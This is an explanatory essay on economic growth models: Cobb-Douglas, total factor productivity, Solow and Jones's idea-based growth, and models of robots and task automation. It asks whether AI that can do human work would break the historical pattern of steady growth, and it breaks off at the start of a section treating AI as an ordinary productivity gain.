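# AI, the Cobb-Douglas growth model and total factor productivity: would automation break the pattern of economic growth?

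## How economists model growth: Cobb-Douglas, total factor productivity and ideas

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually describe it with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from its capital (machines, buildings, software), labour and technology. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which capital and labour keep fixed shares of income however much their quantities change. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for.

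Economists built these tools around a record of very steady growth. In lecture slides titled *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) plots average income per person in the United States since the late nineteenth century against a line rising 2.0% a year, and the data stay close to it. Growth at that pace doubles income every 35 years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that artificial intelligence calls the assumptions behind this regularity into question, because machines able to do essentially all work, including research, could multiply in a way that human workers cannot.

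### The Cobb-Douglas function

The function is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K the stock of capital, L the amount of labour, A total factor productivity, and α a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one-third. Then 1% more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, 1% more labour raises it by about two-thirds of a percent, and 1% more of both raises it by 1%. Economists call that last property constant returns to scale. More of one input alone meets diminishing returns. Doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by 26%, and doubling it again raises output by another 26%, though the second doubling takes twice as many new machines as the first.

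If markets are competitive, the exponents are also shares of income. Firms that compete for workers keep hiring until one more worker adds to output exactly what that worker costs. The wage then equals the marginal product of labour, which for this function is (1−α)Y/L, so total wages across all L workers are (1−α)Y. The labour share of income is therefore 1−α, and by the same reasoning the owners of capital receive α. These shares don't depend on K, L or A. For example, if α is one-third and the workforce doubles while capital stays the same, output rises 59% and each worker's wage falls 21%. The total wage bill therefore also rises 59%, and the labour share is still two-thirds.

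Behind the fixed shares lies an assumption about how easily firms swap one input for the other. The capital-labour elasticity of substitution, ε, is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by one percent. Write w for the wage and r for the yearly cost of using a unit of capital. Competition sets w = (1−α)Y/L and r = αY/K, and dividing one by the other gives

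K/L = [α/(1−α)] × (w/r)

In a Cobb-Douglas function, if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use 10% more capital per worker, so the elasticity of substitution, ε, is exactly 1. The change in quantities offsets the change in prices, and capital and labour keep the same shares of income. When ε is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, and an input that becomes relatively plentiful loses income share. When ε is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the plentiful input gains share. The CES function is more general and allows any constant value of ε. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), economists turned to it when labour shares in advanced economies began to fall from the 1980s, which a Cobb-Douglas function rules out by construction.

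### Where the exponents came from

The formula is older than its name. Biddle (2012) credits it to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, while Paul Douglas himself pointed to the Englishman Philip Wicksteed. What Douglas added was the idea of fitting it to data. In the spring of 1927, as Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled, he drew three curves on logarithmic paper for American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922: workers employed, fixed capital, and physical output. Capital had grown fastest and labour slowest, and the output curve lay between a quarter and a third of the way up from labour to capital. He asked Charles Cobb, a mathematician at Amherst College, for a function that would express this. Cobb proposed one whose exponents add up to 1, and the method of least squares gave

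Y = 1.01 K^0.25 L^0.75

The National Bureau of Economic Research had separately estimated labour's share of value added in manufacturing for 1909–19 at 74.1%, almost exactly the exponent on labour.

That match made the function's reputation, but the underlying data were rough. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of Douglas's Production Function Research Program*, describes how Douglas pieced the capital series together from partial census returns, commodity prices and bold proportionality assumptions. The fitted values missed actual output by 4.2% on average, though the close fit is less impressive because all three series trended upwards for most of the period. Sumner Slichter, who discussed the paper at its first presentation, criticised the capital figures and the lack of any place for technological change in the equation. His point about technological change was fair. The 1.01 is a constant,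 so the original Cobb-Douglas equation explains 23 years of industrial growth entirely by increases in labour and capital.

The first study assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that the two exponents sum to 1. David Durand of Cornell suggested testing this by estimating them separately. By the late 1940s Douglas had about 3,500 observations from the United States and other countries, and he found that the exponents still summed to very nearly 1, at roughly 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital. Meanwhile, revised national accounts had lowered the measured labour share to about 65%, in line with the labour exponent. Economists have commonly used a capital exponent of about one-third ever since.

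### The regularities a growth model has to match

In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor set down a short list of "stylized facts" that he thought any theory of growth should reproduce:

- output per worker grows at a steady rate;
- capital per worker grows too;
- the rate of return on capital has no trend;
- the ratio of capital to output has no trend;
- the shares of income going to profits and wages have no trend.

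Kaldor offered no systematic data, but Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, supplied some for the postwar United States and United Kingdom. The flat lines through their American series correspond to a gross return on capital of 11.1% a year, a capital stock of 2.89 times annual output and a labour share of 68% in the corporate sector. Any two of the last three facts on Kaldor's list imply the third, and these figures are consistent with one another. A return of 11.1% on capital worth 2.89 years of output is 32% of output, which is what remains after labour's 68%.

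The facts hold as a first approximation, with important exceptions. Output per worker has grown more slowly in both countries since the 1970s. The American labour share has fallen since 1990. Britain's fell in the 1970s and 1980s but then recovered to its long-run average of two-thirds, so the American decline is not universal among advanced economies. Trammell and Korinek note that growth at a constant rate is itself recent, since the world economy clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution. Kaldor's list describes the industrial era, so a model that reproduces it has been tested against a couple of centuries of data at most.

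### The Solow model: why capital alone cannot sustain growth

Before 1956, the leading theory of growth was Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar's, which assumed that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions (ε = 0). Their model seemed to imply that a poor country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow recalled finding this implausible, although he could no longer say exactly why. He responded with *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), which let firms vary the proportions. Trevor Swan, an Australian economist, independently reached much the same model in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), which also used a Cobb-Douglas function.

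The model runs as follows. People save a constant fraction of output, i, and their saving pays for new capital. Some existing capital wears out each year, a fraction d of the total. The workforce grows at rate n, and each new worker needs equipment before capital per worker can rise at all. Writing k for capital per worker, its change over time is

dk/dt = i A k^α − (n + d) k

The first term is new investment per worker. The second is the investment needed just to stand still. (Solow's original version has no d, because he counted output after making good depreciation.)

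Diminishing returns decide what happens next. Output per worker, A k^α, rises more and more slowly as k rises, while the cost of standing still rises in proportion to k. Sooner or later the second catches the first. An illustration with A fixed at 1, α at one-third, a saving rate of 24%, depreciation of 5% and workforce growth of 1% shows the squeeze:

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | New investment | Needed to stand still | Growth of capital per worker |
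|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 18% a year |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 9% a year |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 3.5% a year |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.29 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −1.4% a year |

An economy that starts anywhere in the table ends up at 8 units of capital and 2 units of output per worker, and stays there. Total output still grows at 1% a year because the workforce does, but output per worker no longer grows.

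If the saving rate is cut to 12%, the resting point falls to 2.8 units of capital and 1.41 units of output per worker. Raising the rate from 12% to 24% would make the economy 41% richer per worker. Growth would be faster for some years while capital built up, and then it would stop again. Solow stated the general result that the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on "the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense", and not on the saving rate.

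So let A grow, at a rate g. Each improvement raises output directly, and because people save part of the extra output it also pays for more capital, which raises output again. The two effects together give long-run growth in output per worker of g/(1−α). With α at one-third, TFP growth of 1% a year sustains growth of 1.5% a year in output per worker. Capital grows at the same rate as output, the return on capital stays flat and wages rise with output per worker, all of which matches Kaldor's list. (A reader who goes back to the 1956 article will find a lower figure for output growth, n + αg/(1−α), and a capital-output ratio that rises for ever. Both come from a slip in the algebra.)

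Economists often describe the same progress as labour-augmenting, meaning that each worker becomes the equivalent of more and more workers. In a Cobb-Douglas function the two descriptions are interchangeable, because multiplying L by some factor has the same effect as multiplying A by that factor raised to the power 1−α. The growth rates differ, however, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. Trammell and Korinek put labour-augmenting progress in the developed world at about 2% a year, which corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.3% a year if α is one-third.

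Whether growth per worker halts depends on the shape of the production function. Solow briefly considered an economy in which capital and labour are gross substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 2. If people in that economy save enough, capital and output per worker rise without limit, even without technological progress.

### Growth accounting and the TFP residual

The Solow model puts the whole weight of long-run growth on A, which nobody can observe directly. Economists infer it by subtraction. Turning the Cobb-Douglas function into growth rates gives

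growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1−α) × growth of L

Statistical offices publish figures for output, capital and labour. Economists usually set α equal to capital's share of income, relying on the competitive argument set out above. Solow calculated TFP this way in 1957 for the United States between 1909 and 1949. Others had calculated TFP before him, but Felipe and McCombie (2024) note in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* that he was the first to tie it explicitly to a production function. This is why TFP is also called the Solow residual.

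Suppose an economy's output grows 2.5% in a year while its capital grows 3% and its labour 0.8%, and α is one-third. Capital contributes a third of 3%, or 1.00 percentage point, and labour contributes two-thirds of 0.8%, or 0.53. TFP growth is the remainder, 2.5 − 1.00 − 0.53, or about 0.97%.

Output per worker in this example grew 1.7%. Growth accounting attributes 0.97 points of that to TFP and the remaining 0.73 to capital per worker. The Solow model attributes more of the growth to TFP, because much of the new capital exists only because rising TFP increased output. In that model, TFP growth of 0.97% can sustain growth in output per worker of 0.97/(2/3), or 1.45%. Only the remaining quarter of a point comes from capital growing faster than output, which cannot continue indefinitely. Both calculations use the same data, so a claim that productivity explains some fraction of growth means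 little unless the reader knows which calculation was used.

A residual also includes every error and omission in the other terms. Dale Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) pointed out in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* that TFP measurement assumes constant returns to scale, producers in equilibrium, and official statistics that match the real quantities of output and input. When one of these assumptions fails, the discrepancy becomes part of A.

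Education is the clearest case. If L counts hours of work and ignores skill, a better-educated workforce looks like better technology. Suppose that in the example above schooling raised the quality of the average hour by 0.5% a year. Counting that improvement as labour would lower TFP growth from 0.97% to 0.63%. Undercounting capital growth by one percentage point would make the same difference. The business cycle also affects measured TFP. Douglas conceded that his capital index included idle plant, so his equation predicted too much output in depressions. In growth accounting, the same flaw appears as a fall in TFP during a recession, even though no production knowledge has been lost. Market power distorts the weights, because monopoly profits raise the income of capital owners above what capital adds to output. A also rises when workers and capital move to firms that use them better, even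 if no firm learns anything new.

Felipe and McCombie argue that three old criticisms undermine the aggregate production function altogether, and that economists forgot them without answering them. In the 1950s Joan Robinson asked what unit could be used to measure capital, K. A lathe and a warehouse have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up their values in money, but those values depend on the rate of profit, which the production function is supposed to help explain. Another criticism is that the production functions of many firms can be combined into a single one for the whole economy only under very restrictive conditions.

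Their remaining criticism starts from the accounting identity that total income equals wages plus profits. If the shares of wages and profits are stable, that identity alone can be rearranged into something that looks just like a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents equal to the shares, whatever technology the firms use. The residual then equals a weighted average of the growth of wages and the growth of the return on capital. This makes the agreement between exponents and income shares that pleased Douglas much less impressive, at least where researchers measure output by its value. It does less damage to growth accounting as a description, because the residual still records how much faster income has grown than inputs. Reading the residual as a measure of technology depends on the assumptions Jorgenson and Griliches listed. Solow himself kept using the aggregate production function, although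 he said of it, "I was very skeptical about this device myself".

### Where A comes from: ideas and researchers

The Solow model takes the rate of technological improvement as given. Paul Romer, who received the Nobel prize in 2018, made that improvement something the model explains. He started from the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Jones illustrates this by comparing ideas with computers. A computer makes one worker more productive, so a thousand workers need a thousand computers, whereas a single new idea, such as how to use electricity, can make any number of workers more productive at once.

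Non-rivalry changes the returns to scale. To double output with existing knowledge, an economy needs twice the capital and twice the labour, but it can reuse the same ideas. If its ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. In the Cobb-Douglas function, doubling K, L and A together multiplies output by four. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on capital per worker rather than total capital.

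The next step is a production function for the ideas themselves:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research input, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for their skill. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, reflects how researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, for example when two teams race to the same discovery. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce 68% more ideas in a year. The parameter β measures diminishing returns in research, or how strongly each advance lowers the growth from a given research effort.

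Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = R^λ / A^β

Romer's 1990 model corresponds to β = 0. The denominator is then 1, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever, and doubling that number raises the growth rate permanently. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that research effort has risen for decades, in America and worldwide, while growth has not risen with it.

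Jones's alternative, published in 1995, makes β greater than zero. In this model, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, research still produces the ideas, but lasting growth requires ever more research input. In the slides for *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a lecture to young researchers, Jones (2022) lists forerunners going back to Kenneth Arrow in 1962 and two similar models by Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom from the late 1990s.

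The long-run growth rate follows in two lines. For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ / A^β has to stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Hence

growth of A = λ × (growth of R) / β

The economy converges to this rate on its own. If technology grows faster than this, A^β grows faster than R^λ and progress slows down, and the reverse happens if technology grows more slowly.

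Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that research input grows 4% a year, λ is 0.75 and β is 3. Then A grows at 0.75 × 4% / 3, or 1% a year, and with α at one-third, income per person grows at 1.5%. If a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and research input then goes back to growing 4% a year, growth in A jumps from 1% to 1.68% and then drifts back to 1%. The level of technology ends up 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. Like a higher saving rate in the Solow model, the extra researchers permanently raise income per person but not its long-run growth rate.

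If research input stops growing, growth in A slows gradually, because each new idea adds proportionally less than the one before. With the same numbers, growth in A falls from 1% to 0.5% after 33 years and to 0.25% after a century.

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the review article behind the lectures, concludes that for more than fifty years US growth has been well above the rate the model implies is sustainable. Rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of people doing research have all raised growth, but none of these can increase forever. People can spend only so many years in school, and the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attribute more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to rising educational attainment and research intensity.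 If that estimate is right, less than half a percentage point of the 2% annual trend would remain once those sources stop contributing. The calculation depends on the model being right, which steady 2% growth cannot confirm, because a series of temporary boosts can look like a permanent trend for decades.

In the very long run, the only remaining source of growth is an increase in the number of people who could become researchers. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021), an account of Jones's work, reported that population projections for the United States point to fewer such people. According to Fernald and Jones, though, the world's research workforce could keep expanding fast for some decades as China, India and other developing countries catch up. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the working-paper version of the review, also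 asks how many talented inventors the world has missed because they were born in poor countries or because they were women.

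## What fails in Cobb-Douglas when machines can do human work

In the Solow model and in Jones's model of research, the number of people eventually limits growth. Machines able to do human work would loosen that limit. A Cobb-Douglas function with a fixed α cannot show this, because labour keeps the same weight however capable the machines become. The function therefore understates how much output could rise. It can also overstate the gain when machines become extremely good at a few tasks and people still have to do the rest.

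### Robots that replace workers

If a Cobb-Douglas economy with α at one-third gets 1,000 times as much capital but keeps the same workforce and technology, its output rises only tenfold, because all the new capital consists of tools for the existing workers.

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that can also turn capital into workers. Building on earlier work by Hanson (2001) and Sasaki (2023), they write

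Y = A (zK)^α (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

Here z is the share of capital that serves as equipment, and the rest serves as robots, which could also be computers running software. One unit of capital can replace θ workers, so a robot that does one person's job takes 1/θ units of capital. Robots and people are perfect substitutes in this model, and both need equipment to work with.

Whether anyone builds robots depends on what the same capital could earn as equipment. Suppose that all capital is equipment to begin with, so z = 1. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. One more unit of capital in the form of robots adds θ workers, and each of them adds (1−α)Y/L. Robots pay when θ(1−α)Y/L is larger than αY/K, which means when

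K/L > α / ((1−α)θ)

For example, suppose α is one-third, capital per worker is $300,000 and output per worker is $100,000 a year. The average worker then earns $66,667, and the owners of capital earn $33,333 on $300,000, a return of 11.1%. A machine that does one worker's job brings in $66,667 a year, so it returns more than 11.1% if it costs less than $600,000, assuming it wears out no faster than other equipment and costs nothing extra to run.

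Past that point, firms divide their capital so that a dollar earns the same in either use. Solving for z gives α(K + L/θ) of equipment and a combined workforce, human and robot, of (1−α)(θK + L). With these amounts in the production function, it becomes

Y = A α^α (1−α)^(1−α) (θ^(1−α) K + θ^(−α) L)

Output is now linear in K and L. Diminishing returns to capital have gone, because every addition to equipment comes with robots to operate it. If a worker-equivalent costs $300,000 in the example above, the difference looks like this:

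| Capital, as a multiple of the start | Output without robots | Output with robots | Human workers' share of income with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 5.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 4.64 | 53.4 | 1% |

The human wage in this example falls 21% when the robots arrive. After that, improvements in A still raise it, but more capital doesn't, because each worker competes with a machine that costs the same however many there are.

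An economy can switch to robots even if they never get cheaper, because the break-even price rises as the economy accumulates capital. When α is one-third, that price is twice the capital per worker. Suppose enough robots to replace one worker cost $6 million, ten times the current break-even price. If capital per worker grows 2% a year and the cost of robots stays the same, they become profitable after 116 years. If their cost also falls 20% a year, they become profitable after nine and a half. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines capable of all work at any cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

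Much depends on the assumption of perfect substitution. Klaus Prettner used a similar function in 2019, with a separate stock of automation capital added to labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reproduces that case but objects that it needs an elasticity of substitution between automation and labour far above existing estimates. That is a good reason not to use the robot model for today's economy. The objection applies less to an economy with machines that can do whole jobs, because the estimates come from machines that could not.

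A constant labour share doesn't rule out rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, while consumer goods still come from a Cobb-Douglas function of machines and people. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital. With α at one-third, capital growing 30% a year would raise consumption by about 9% a year, and workers in the consumer industries would keep two-thirds of those industries' income. They set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly 1 in those industries. Labour would limit consumption growth if the elasticity were lower, and the labour share would fall if it were higher.

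### The CES function

The CES function lets that elasticity take any constant value:

Y = A [α K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α) L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

α is now a weight. It equals capital's share of income at the starting point, where K and L are both set to 1, and the share can move afterwards. As ε approaches 1, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function. As ε grows without limit, it approaches A[αK + (1−α)L], in which a unit of capital always replaces the same amount of labour.

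The next table starts from K = L = A = 1, with α at one-third, and increases only capital.

| ε | Output when capital doubles | Output when capital grows 1,000-fold | Labour share after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 99.95% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.26 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 126 | 6% |
| Infinite | 1.33 | 334 | 0.2% |

After capital doubles, output in the four economies differs by only about a tenth, which errors in the data could easily hide. After capital grows a thousandfold, the economies are very different. If ε is 0.5, output can never exceed 1.5 however much capital accumulates, and nearly all income goes to workers because labour is the scarce input.

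### Machines that can do only some tasks

A single value of ε treats all work alike, but machines replace people completely in some tasks and not at all in others. Task-based models therefore divide production into many tasks. Within a task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The task elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A hospital can use software to read scans, but reading more scans doesn't help if nobody is available to perform surgery, so σ between those two tasks is close to zero.

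If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and each keeps a fixed share of spending, s. Making one task 1,000 times more productive multiplies output by 1,000^s. If that task accounts for 2% of GDP, output rises by 15%. A millionfold improvement raises output by 32%, and output has no upper limit as the task's productivity keeps rising.

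Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show how different the answer is when σ is below 1. Sort all tasks into a group that machines take over, with combined output X, and the rest, with combined output N. Then

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = b X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b) N^((σ−1)/σ)

where b is a weight. Under competition, the first group's share of GDP, s, equals the fraction of the right-hand side that its term makes up. Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at that group of tasks. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the X term shrinks to zero as X grows. The remaining term is 1−s of the original total. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

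new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making a task with share s of GDP infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1−s). A task that accounts for 2% of GDP can therefore raise output by at most about 2%, and a thousandfold improvement in its productivity delivers almost all of that gain. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit total output in this way "weak links".

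They apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP. They also apply it to a third of GDP, reasoning that labour receives about two-thirds of GDP and that perhaps half of this pays for cognitive work a person could do remotely at a computer. The table gives output after infinite automation as a multiple of output before it.

| σ | All software (s = 2%) | All cognitive work (s = one-third) |
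|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19% (they give 18%). The result is sensitive to σ, especially when the automated share is large. Cobb-Douglas is an extreme case because it implies that infinite productivity in even one small task would make output infinite. It also implies that a task's share of income never changes. But computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

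The formula, however, holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, when in practice the people whose work software had taken over could move into those tasks. If all of them moved and inputs were fully interchangeable, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s), making the exponent in the formula 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). The gain would double from 2% to 4% for software at σ = 0.5, and rise from 19% to 78% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3. These are upper limits, because few accountants could quickly become electricians, and those who did would need vans and tools. Even so, the low ceilings are much more reliable for software than for a third of the economy.

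Papers in this field use "essential" in two ways. For Jones and Tonetti, a task is essential if unlimited amounts of every other task still leave output finite, which requires σ below 1. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) calls every task in a Cobb-Douglas function essential, which is true in the weaker sense that output is zero if any task goes undone. But a Cobb-Douglas economy can make up for doing very little of one task by doing vastly more of another.

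### Letting automation change the exponent

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model keeps Cobb-Douglas and lets α move. In the simple version that BBVA OpenMind presents, a task that nobody has automated takes one unit of labour for each unit of output, and an automated task takes one unit of capital instead. Suppose the tasks have equal weight and machines do a fraction f of them. Capital spreads over f of the tasks and labour over the other 1−f, so

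Y = A (K/f)^f (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which α equals the fraction of tasks that machines perform. Automation raises α, which is also capital's share of income. That raises long-run growth in output per worker, which is still g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1% a year, moving α from one-third to one-half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%, and α = 0.9 would give 10%. As α approaches 1, labour stops limiting growth.

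Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution. Under Zeira's model, growth and the capital share should therefore have been rising all along, but this contradicts Kaldor's facts.

Economists have proposed two solutions. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 model, now the standard task framework, orders tasks from 0 to 1 and has capital perform those below a threshold. Automation raises the threshold, but the economy also creates new tasks for people, which can restore labour's share of income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* uses this framework with a Cobb-Douglas function across tasks, and treats each change in the threshold as the net effect of automation and new tasks.

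The other solution is to set σ below 1. Benjamin Jones and Liu showed in 2024 that the capital share can then stay steady, because automating more tasks raises it while better machines lower it by making the automated tasks cheaper. In this setting, the elasticity between capital and labour, ε, is also larger than σ, because when wages rise, firms move tasks from people to machines as well as changing how much of each task they do. An estimate of ε is therefore an upper bound on σ.

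A rising α can also raise or lower wages, because workers get a smaller share of a larger output. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. More automation raises wages while the labour share is above that level and lowers them once it is below. An example is Zeira's function with A set to 1 and ten machines per worker, where each machine can replace one worker in an automated task. The wage is 2.7 when machines do a third of tasks, peaks at about 3.2 when they do 54%, and falls to 2.1 when they do 80%. Output per worker rises throughout, from 4.1 to 10.4.

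Letting the exponent change corrects one of the two errors, because capital can then take over from labour, as in the robot model. Cobb-Douglas still exaggerates the gains from partial automation, because σ is still 1 and unlimited productivity in a single task is enough to make output unlimited.

### Cobb-Douglas as a choice among techniques

A deeper defence of the function starts from firms that cannot substitute capital for labour at all. Suppose each technique fixes output per machine at p and output per worker at q. A factory with K machines and L workers then produces the smaller of pK and qL. Within one technique, extra machines without extra workers stand idle, so the elasticity of substitution is zero.

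Now let firms choose among many techniques, and suppose that the best ones available satisfy p^α q^(1−α) = A. A firm can get more out of each worker only by accepting less from each machine. It does best to pick the technique that leaves nothing idle, so that pK = qL = Y. It follows that

Y = (pK)^α (qL)^(1−α) = A K^α L^(1−α)

The whole menu behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function even though no single technique does.

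Hendrik Houthakker gave an early explanation in the 1950s of why the menu of techniques should have a Cobb-Douglas shape. Felipe and McCombie (2010) summarise his result in *On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions*. If firms use capital and labour in fixed proportions and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very large and most are small, they add up to a Cobb-Douglas function with diminishing returns. In a 2005 paper, Charles Jones applied similar mathematics to ideas. New techniques arrive at random, with the productivities of capital and labour following separate Pareto distributions, and the best techniques form a Cobb-Douglas menu. On this account, substitution is hard in the short run, while a firm is committed to one technique, and becomes easier as it adopts others.

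Growiec (2006) replied that the result depends on the two distributions being independent. If techniques that make good use of labour also tend to make good use of capital, or tend not to, the menu can take other shapes, including CES. His later paper, *A new class of production functions*, shows that very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb-Douglas result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses the same kind of aggregation and reaches a different outcome. Each firm combines steps of work in fixed proportions, and firms differ in how effectively they can use AI. For one distribution of that effectiveness, the economy as a whole follows a CES function in which the labour of managing AI substitutes for the rest of production.

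Choice among techniques can explain why an elasticity near 1 might appear in an economy whose individual factories are rigid, but it gives no general reason for the elasticity to be exactly 1. The larger problem with applying this argument to AI is that it assumes every available technique needs some labour. A machine that does a whole job is a technique that needs none, and the robot model adds such a technique to Cobb-Douglas. α would stay the same only if future techniques followed the same statistical pattern as past ones.

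### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Many economists would reply that Cobb-Douglas has fitted the data for almost a century. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, argue that it could hardly have done otherwise, because of the accounting identity described earlier. Write the identity as Y = wL + rK, where w is the average wage and r now stands for the rate of profit. In growth rates it becomes

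growth of Y = [(1−α) × growth of w + α × growth of r] + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

where α is nothing more than the share of profits in income. If that share is constant, adding up the growth rates over time gives

Y = C w^(1−α) r^α K^α L^(1−α)

with C a constant. If wages also grow steadily and the rate of profit has no trend, as on Kaldor's list, the w and r terms together grow at a constant rate. The equation then has the form of a Cobb-Douglas function with steady TFP growth.

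A Cobb-Douglas function still fits closely when the shares of capital and labour are not quite constant. Herbert Simon calculated the error from fitting one to data generated by the accounting identity with fixed wages and profit rates. He let the ratio of capital to labour range from 0.2 to 5, wider than in any study he knew of. The largest error was below 15%, and he expected the average to be under 5% for realistic ratios.

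In 1974, Anwar Shaikh invented data on output and capital per worker that spelled HUMBUG when plotted, and combined them with the income shares that Solow had used for the United States. Using Solow's 1957 method, he found that a Cobb-Douglas function fitted the data almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996. Solow replied that his method was never a test of the function, because it used the income shares to calculate A. He also showed that the function no longer fitted the HUMBUG data when a steady time trend replaced the calculated A. Felipe and McCombie ran that version on Solow's American data and estimated an exponent on capital of −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Solow's check therefore doesn't support Cobb-Douglas for the real economy either.

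Simulations give stronger evidence, because the person running them knows the true technology. Felipe and McCombie describe ten imaginary firms with a true exponent of 0.75 on capital and 0.25 on labour. The firms set prices by adding a third to their wage costs, which gives labour three-quarters of income. Fitting a Cobb-Douglas function to the value of output and capital gave exponents of 0.25 for capital and 0.75 for labour. These match the income shares and are the reverse of the true exponents. When the researchers replaced the physical quantities with random numbers, so that the firms had no production function, they got the same exponents and another very good fit.

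Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter obtained a similar result in 1982 with simulated firms that did not maximise profits. Each firm used one technique with fixed proportions and looked for a better one only if its rate of profit fell below 16%. When they set up the model to resemble Solow's data, a Cobb-Douglas function often explained more than 99% of the variation in output.

The economy could still have a Cobb-Douglas technology. Competitive firms with such a technology would produce constant shares, but so would firms that add a constant markup to their costs, and data in money can't distinguish between the two. Felipe and McCombie accept that data in physical units could, but Robinson's old objection was that a whole country's capital has no such unit. The criticism also applies to CES, because Felipe and McCombie show that the same identity can take the form of a CES function when the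 shares change. Estimates of ε from such data, including those that economists use to argue that σ is low, are open to the same doubt. The infinite-automation formula is still logically correct, but the value of σ to put into it is less certain than the literature suggests.

In 1971, Franklin Fisher ran 830 simulations of economies with two, four or eight firms, in which each firm had its own Cobb-Douglas function. He knew that no aggregate production function existed in these economies, yet an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function still fitted well and even predicted wages. Fisher concluded that it would keep working as long as labour's share of income stayed roughly constant, for whatever reason. Machines that replaced workers on a large scale would change that share, so a good fit from years when it barely moved is weak evidence about what would happen then.

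Even if the technology really is Cobb-Douglas, past data would not show that a fitted Cobb-Douglas function will later fail. In the robot model with α at one-third, suppose a worker-equivalent of robots costs $900,000 and never gets cheaper. Capital per worker starts at $300,000 and grows 2% a year. For 20 years no firm builds a robot, and an economist who fitted the function to those years would find a capital exponent of exactly one-third and no errors. In the twenty-first year capital per worker passes $450,000, firms start to build robots, and from then on the fitted function predicts too little output.

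## The case that AI is an ordinary addition to productivity

Many economists expect AI to make some tasks cheaper over the next ten years, as earlier office and factory technologies did. A forecast for that period may not depend on whether machines eventually replace labour altogether. Economists can use standard growth accounting to estimate how much of the economy AI affects and how much it saves there. The total saving is AI's contribution to TFP.

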